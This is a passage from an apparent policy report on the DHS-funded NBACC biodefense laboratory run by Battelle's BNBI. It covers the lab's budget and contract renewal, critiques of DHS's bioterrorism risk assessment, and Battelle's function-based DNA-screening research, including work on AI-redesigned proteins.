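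S&T's overall budget is an even poorer guide. The 2027 request was $754 million, compared with $831.2 million in the 2026 agreement, but a transfer of work accounts for most of the difference. The 2026 law moved about $54 million of work to S&T from a DHS office that dealt with weapons of mass destruction, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The administration had sent Congress its 2027 request on April 3, before that law passed.

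In June, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended $99.6 billion in discretionary funding for DHS in fiscal 2027. BNBI's average of $43.5 million a year is less than 0.05% of that, so DHS could close NBACC or double its funding without visibly changing the total.

The administration also asked to cut S&T's positions from 573 to 408, or 29 percent. These are federal jobs, and the scientists who run NBACC's experiments work mainly for BNBI, so the cut would not directly remove them. It could still affect the center if it fell on the officials who set BNBI's tasks, judge its performance and check its bills. A contractor with fewer federal supervisors has more freedom in practice, which is a particular concern at a laboratory whose work is partly secret.

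### The next contract

As the 2015 contract neared its end, DHS announced that it planned to give the next one to BNBI without a competition. The trade site OrangeSlices AI reported in *DHS announces intent to re-award $480M National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* that the decision followed a comprehensive review of BNBI's performance.

Federal purchasing rules allow an agency to skip competition in order to maintain a research center of this type. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the sponsor must also review the center before renewing its agreement, including whether it still needs the center, whether other sources could do the work, and whether the center is efficient and its costs are reasonable. A good report on BNBI's performance therefore covers only part of what DHS is supposed to consider.

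DHS has sensible reasons to keep the same operator. A new one would have to take over a high-containment laboratory, its permits and its criminal evidence without interrupting the work, and only two organizations bid in 2015. But Lovelace fought for the contract, and only BNBI has ever run NBACC. Without a rival proposal, DHS has little to compare BNBI's costs with. It also loses the scrutiny of a competitor, which would have had a strong reason to look for conflicts of interest in Battelle's other business.

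DHS evidently did not have the new contract ready in time. The old contract, awarded in 2015, reached ten years in September 2025, and that month DHS placed a $2.2 million order under it for building support, upgrades and repairs. The order's description in HigherGov's *HSHQDC15C00064-70RSAT25FR0000019* (2025) includes the words "the NBACC II extension". DHS at one point had until September 22, 2026 to place further orders, but later moved that date up to July 21. It may have expected the new contract to be in place by then, though HigherGov gives no reason for the change.

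A laboratory can stay open after an ordering period ends because work DHS has already ordered can continue, though the department can't place new orders. The repair order ran until September 29. DHS could also have extended the contract again, which had $64.1 million left under its ceiling. That was enough for almost a year and a half at the average spending rate, if Congress supplied the money.

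HigherGov last updated its entry for the old contract on June 30, 2026, three weeks before the ordering period was due to end. At that time it still listed BNBI as the incumbent in a forecast for the next contract. These records don't show whether DHS later signed the new contract or extended the old one.

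## How does this work inform Battelle's view of engineered biological risk?

Battelle's scientists think that guarding and listing dangerous organisms is no longer enough now that people can order custom DNA and build with it. They think screeners should judge a piece of DNA by what it does. It is hard to tell how much of this view comes from NBACC.

Battelle's main paper on the subject, from 2022, relies on published experiments and public databases, so writing it would not have required access to anything at Fort Detrick. NBACC's staff cannot share classified results with uncleared colleagues at Battelle. Battelle also sells DNA-screening software in competition with other firms, so giving that business restricted NBACC data would defeat the purpose of the FFRDC conflict-of-interest rules. General lessons are harder to restrict, because a scientist who has spent years measuring pathogens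 will have opinions about which threats are realistic and could take them to another job at Battelle without disclosing secrets.

The best-documented connection is the bioterrorism risk assessment, DHS's estimate of which biological attacks pose the most risk, because Battelle carried out the first one.

### Battelle and the bioterrorism risk assessment

The April 2004 presidential directive on biodefense required the government to assess biological threats regularly. According to Okutani, Battelle completed the first assessment in nine months, and DHS sent the classified result to the White House on January 31, 2006. It appeared under the name of NBACC's threat characterization center, although Battelle's subsidiary BNBI did not win the contract to run NBACC until that December. NBACC chooses what to study partly based on gaps in the assessment, so Battelle had helped set the agenda for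 a laboratory that BNBI would soon operate. A year later, Battelle employee Tracy Hale briefed a review committee on the plans for the 2008 edition.

The method came from nuclear reactor safety, as the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk* explains. Analysts break an attack down into a series of choices and events, including the attacker's choice of agent and the government's response. One complete route through the series is a path, and the risk is a sum over all the paths:

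R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p is the probability that an attack follows a path, and c is the expected number of deaths if it does. A path with a 1 percent probability and 1,000 expected deaths adds 10 to the total, as does a path with a 10 percent probability and 100 expected deaths.

Experts gave a range for each probability because they were unsure of the exact values. The computer drew 500 sets of values for each of 28 agents to produce an average risk and a range around it. The team ran the model twice, once using intelligence about terrorist groups and once assuming that the groups could obtain any of the agents. This was sensible because the intelligence was uncertain and could have dominated the result.

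This work barely covered engineered organisms. The 2006 assessment included one altered agent, a bacterium resistant to several drugs, and evidence already existed that somebody had created such a strain. In 2007 NBACC was still working out how to deal with more advanced agents. Battelle probably learned more from the first assessment about missing data on engineered threats than about the threats themselves.

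### Attackers who change their plans

DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. In 2008 its committee recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS corrected its faults. The committee reported mathematical errors, needless complexity and a model of disease spread that required data nobody had. It also objected that the assessment treated a terrorist's decisions as chance events. The committee argued that the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input", because a terrorist may see which attacks a country has prepared for and choose a different one.

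Suppose, for example, that an attack is certain and the attacker will choose either A or B. Experts put the probability of A at 80 percent. With no new defense, A would kill 1,000 people and B would kill 600. The government can afford either a narrow defense that cuts deaths from A by 90 percent or a broad one that halves deaths from either attack.

| Defense | Deaths from A | Deaths from B | Expected deaths if A stays at 80% | Expected deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier option |
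|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 600 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Narrow | 100 | 600 | 200 | 600 |
| Broad | 500 | 300 | 460 | 500 |

The narrow defense looks much better when the probabilities are fixed, but it is worse against an attacker who always picks the deadlier option, because that attacker switches from A to B.

Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. If q is the chance that the attacker picks B after the government has defended against A, expected deaths are 100(1 − q) + 600q, or 100 + 500q. Under the broad defense, expected deaths stay at 460, because it leaves A and B in the same proportion as before and so gives the attacker no new reason to switch. The two defenses are equally good when q is 0.72, so the narrow defense is better unless it would raise the chance of B from 20 percent to more than 72 percent.

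DHS (2008) replied that its probabilities already accounted for intelligent adversaries, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. It accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said it had not affected the results. It also cited a simpler analysis, run alongside the main one, that had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities.

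The analysts' judgment could reflect how terrorists were behaving at the time, but not how they would respond to a new defense, unless DHS asked the analysts again about each one it was considering. DHS had a better case against the committee's alternative models, which assumed that an attacker would know how to cause the most harm. The government's own models could not always predict the consequences of an attack, and DHS doubted that terrorists would do better. In the example, an attacker who wrongly believed that A was still the deadlier option would stay with A, and the narrow defense would work.

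DHS was more conciliatory in public. In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), it promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. Even so, GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had used its assessments to directly inform only 2 of 12 response plans.

The assessments had a clearer effect on NBACC. DHS officials told GAO in 2017 that the most urgent gaps concerned agents that strongly affected the casualty estimates but had very uncertain data. Since 2010, NBACC's results had led DHS to update its data on eight agents.

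In October 2019 DHS combined several existing efforts into a program called Probabilistic Analysis for National Threats, Hazards and Risks (PANTHR), which does much of its research at NBACC. Its head, Lloyd Hough, said in AFCEA's *Planning for Surprise Permits DHS Pandemic Pivot* that before January 2020 his scientists were working on anthrax, plague and other pathogens, but not on coronaviruses. They switched quickly when COVID-19 appeared, and Hough said the program had planned for this by learning to "expect to be surprised". A list of 28 agents would not have helped them, because nobody had yet identified the virus.

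### From organisms to functions

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, but they have to decide whether a sequence is dangerous before anyone has built anything with it. Many compare each ordered sequence with those of listed pathogens and toxins. This works well for a close copy of a known toxin gene but less well for an engineered organism, which may combine parts from several species and so not match any listed organism.

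Lists also produce false alarms. The bacterium that causes anthrax has a gene for lethal factor, part of its toxin, and another for DNA polymerase, which copies its DNA. Harmless bacteria need DNA polymerase too. A screener who checks only which organism a sequence came from may flag both genes, and an expert then has to spend time clearing a harmless order.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, wanted software that could make this distinction. IARPA's *Fun GCAT* describes screening at the time as inadequate because it did not consider what DNA does and could not handle highly engineered sequences. On January 9, 2018, Battelle announced in a release reprinted by SynBioBeta (2018) that IARPA had chosen it to develop threat assessment software under the Fun GCAT program. The aim was to help prevent people from creating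 dangerous organisms.

A year later Omar Tabbaa, Battelle's director of computational biotechnology, explained the company's reasoning in *How Machine Learning Could Keep Dangerous DNA Out of Terrorists’ Hands* (Reardon, 2019). He said that in the past you could take a pathogen, "lock it up and put an army in front of it". Someone who can order a pathogen's DNA may not need the guarded sample.

*Function-based classification of hazardous biological sequences* (Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) is Battelle's fullest account of the alternative. All eight authors worked at Battelle. They built a restricted-access database of sequences that laboratory evidence links to harm and sorted the entries into 15 broad categories, such as damaging cells or interfering with the immune system. They left out many genes that other databases call "virulence factors". An earlier study had found that 69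 percent of the entries in a widely used database of such factors also occur in harmless microbes.

The team tested the categories by comparing disease-causing and harmless strains in eight groups of bacteria. The disease-causing strains had a larger share of hazardous genes in nearly every comparison. For anthrax bacteria the share was 1.1 percent, against 0.5 percent in harmless relatives. The team found 379 hazardous functions markedly more common in the disease-causing groups and only 12 more common in the harmless ones. The method also found signs of disease in a species labeled harmless in the earlier dataset the team used. That label was apparently wrong, since other researchers had shown that the species could infect rice.

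These results support the idea that function can separate dangerous bacteria from safe ones. They do not show that the method works on engineered organisms, because the team did not test any. The team also compared each group only with database entries from the same group, so somebody already had to know roughly what the organism was. The database covered some pathogens much better than others, and a strain that the oil industry uses ended up among the pathogens. Gemler and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and described the method as a foundation for later work. The software also infers what a sequence does from its resemblance to sequences that scientists have already studied, so it moves away from lists of organisms but still depends on a list of known sequences.

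Battelle's commercial screening software, UltraSEQ, applies the same general idea. According to Battelle's *UltraSEQ™ Advanced DNA Sequencing Threat Analysis*, the software compares an order with a proprietary database and ranks matches by whether the law controls them and what type of threat they may present. A company can then review the most serious matches first.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

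Battelle's Craig Bartling and Bryan Gemler co-authored *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), published in Science in October 2025. The team found that screening tools could not reliably detect versions of harmful proteins that AI software had redesigned. They then developed and deployed patches for the tools, which they reported greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work like the originals.

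Only laboratory tests can show whether such proteins would work. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* describes tests that used harmless proteins as stand-ins. In those tests, common design models from early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a given protein. The result was reassuring about those models, but they are now more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

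Bartling and Gemler also helped write *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026). A sequence of concern is a DNA, RNA or protein sequence that experts judge to contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm. Until recently, each screening company decided for itself what counted as one. The team ran about 1.1 million sequences through UltraSEQ and three other tools. The tools agreed on 80.5 percent of them and gave conflicting results for 4.4 percent. There was too little evidence to decide on most of the rest.

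The agreement is weaker than it sounds because the team counted a sequence as agreed to be dangerous if at least one tool flagged it and none cleared it. The verdict could therefore depend on a single tool while the others were undecided. Agreement was also much lower, at 52.8 percent, for sequences from the regulated pathogens and toxins themselves. The team then worked with DNA manufacturers, scientists and policy experts on common rules, which reduced the disputes over controlled viruses by 44.3 percent. The toolmakers, including Battelle, updated their software to match these rules.

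Alexanian and colleagues list criteria based on function among their priorities for 2026 and are developing tests for AI-redesigned proteins. They also want screening to extend beyond DNA orders to protein design software, laboratory information systems and general-purpose AI models. In July, Bartling and Gemler joined many of the same colleagues on another paper about AI-assisted protein design, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). These papers are good evidence of what two Battelle scientists think, but they have authors from many organizations and are not statements of company policy.

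### How likely is an engineered attack?

Battelle's papers on screening are about hazard, the harm a sequence could do. They contain much less about risk, which also depends on whether anyone has the intention and skill to use the sequence. The papers therefore help estimate the consequences (c) in the risk assessment formula, but hardly help estimate the probability (p).

Critics of official threat estimates are mostly concerned with p. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that DHS's risk assessment was a computational advance, but argues that it emphasized high-consequence scenarios and gave little weight to what is known about adversaries' intentions and abilities. The center adds that the public cannot use the assessment to judge how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other dangers. The 2006 edition supports this criticism because it divided every result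 by an undisclosed number so that the risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. Readers could see which agents were riskier than others, but not whether any of them was likely to kill ten people or ten thousand.

American planners had made a related mistake in 1942. Okutani recounts that once they decided biological warfare was probable, they stopped estimating how likely it was and studied only what it could do. The program had cost more than $44 million by the end of the war. Its one successful vaccine, against the cattle disease rinderpest, came from a project that began without any study of the virus as a weapon.

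DHS's reply to the National Research Council gave the skeptics some support. Defending its method, DHS argued that biological attacks involve many complex steps and that even technically competent terrorists would be unlikely to work out how to do the most damage. The council's committee was more alarmed, writing in 2008 that bioengineering was "no longer the exclusive purview of state sponsors of terrorism". AI tools have since made expert help easier to get. This weakens any argument that relies on terrorists' lack of skill, but it does not show that more of them want to attempt an engineered attack.

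Screening can be worthwhile even if such attacks are unlikely, because it also catches accidents and costs far less than an epidemic. But Battelle has a financial interest in this conclusion. It sells UltraSEQ partly as a way to comply with federal screening guidance, so stricter rules would probably bring it customers. In its 2022 paper, Battelle called traditional screening unsustainable because of the labor involved and proposed the kind of analysis it sells. However, Battelle's scientists helped publish the weaknesses of screening tools in 2025, which a company interested only in sales might have preferred to keep quiet.

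Other researchers have reached the same conclusion about function. Able, Alexanian and colleagues argue in *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (2026) that screening by resemblance flags harmless sequences and can miss dangerous ones that look unfamiliar. Neither Bartling nor Gemler is an author. Several authors work for other organizations that make screening tools or DNA, so they are independent of Battelle but not of the industry.
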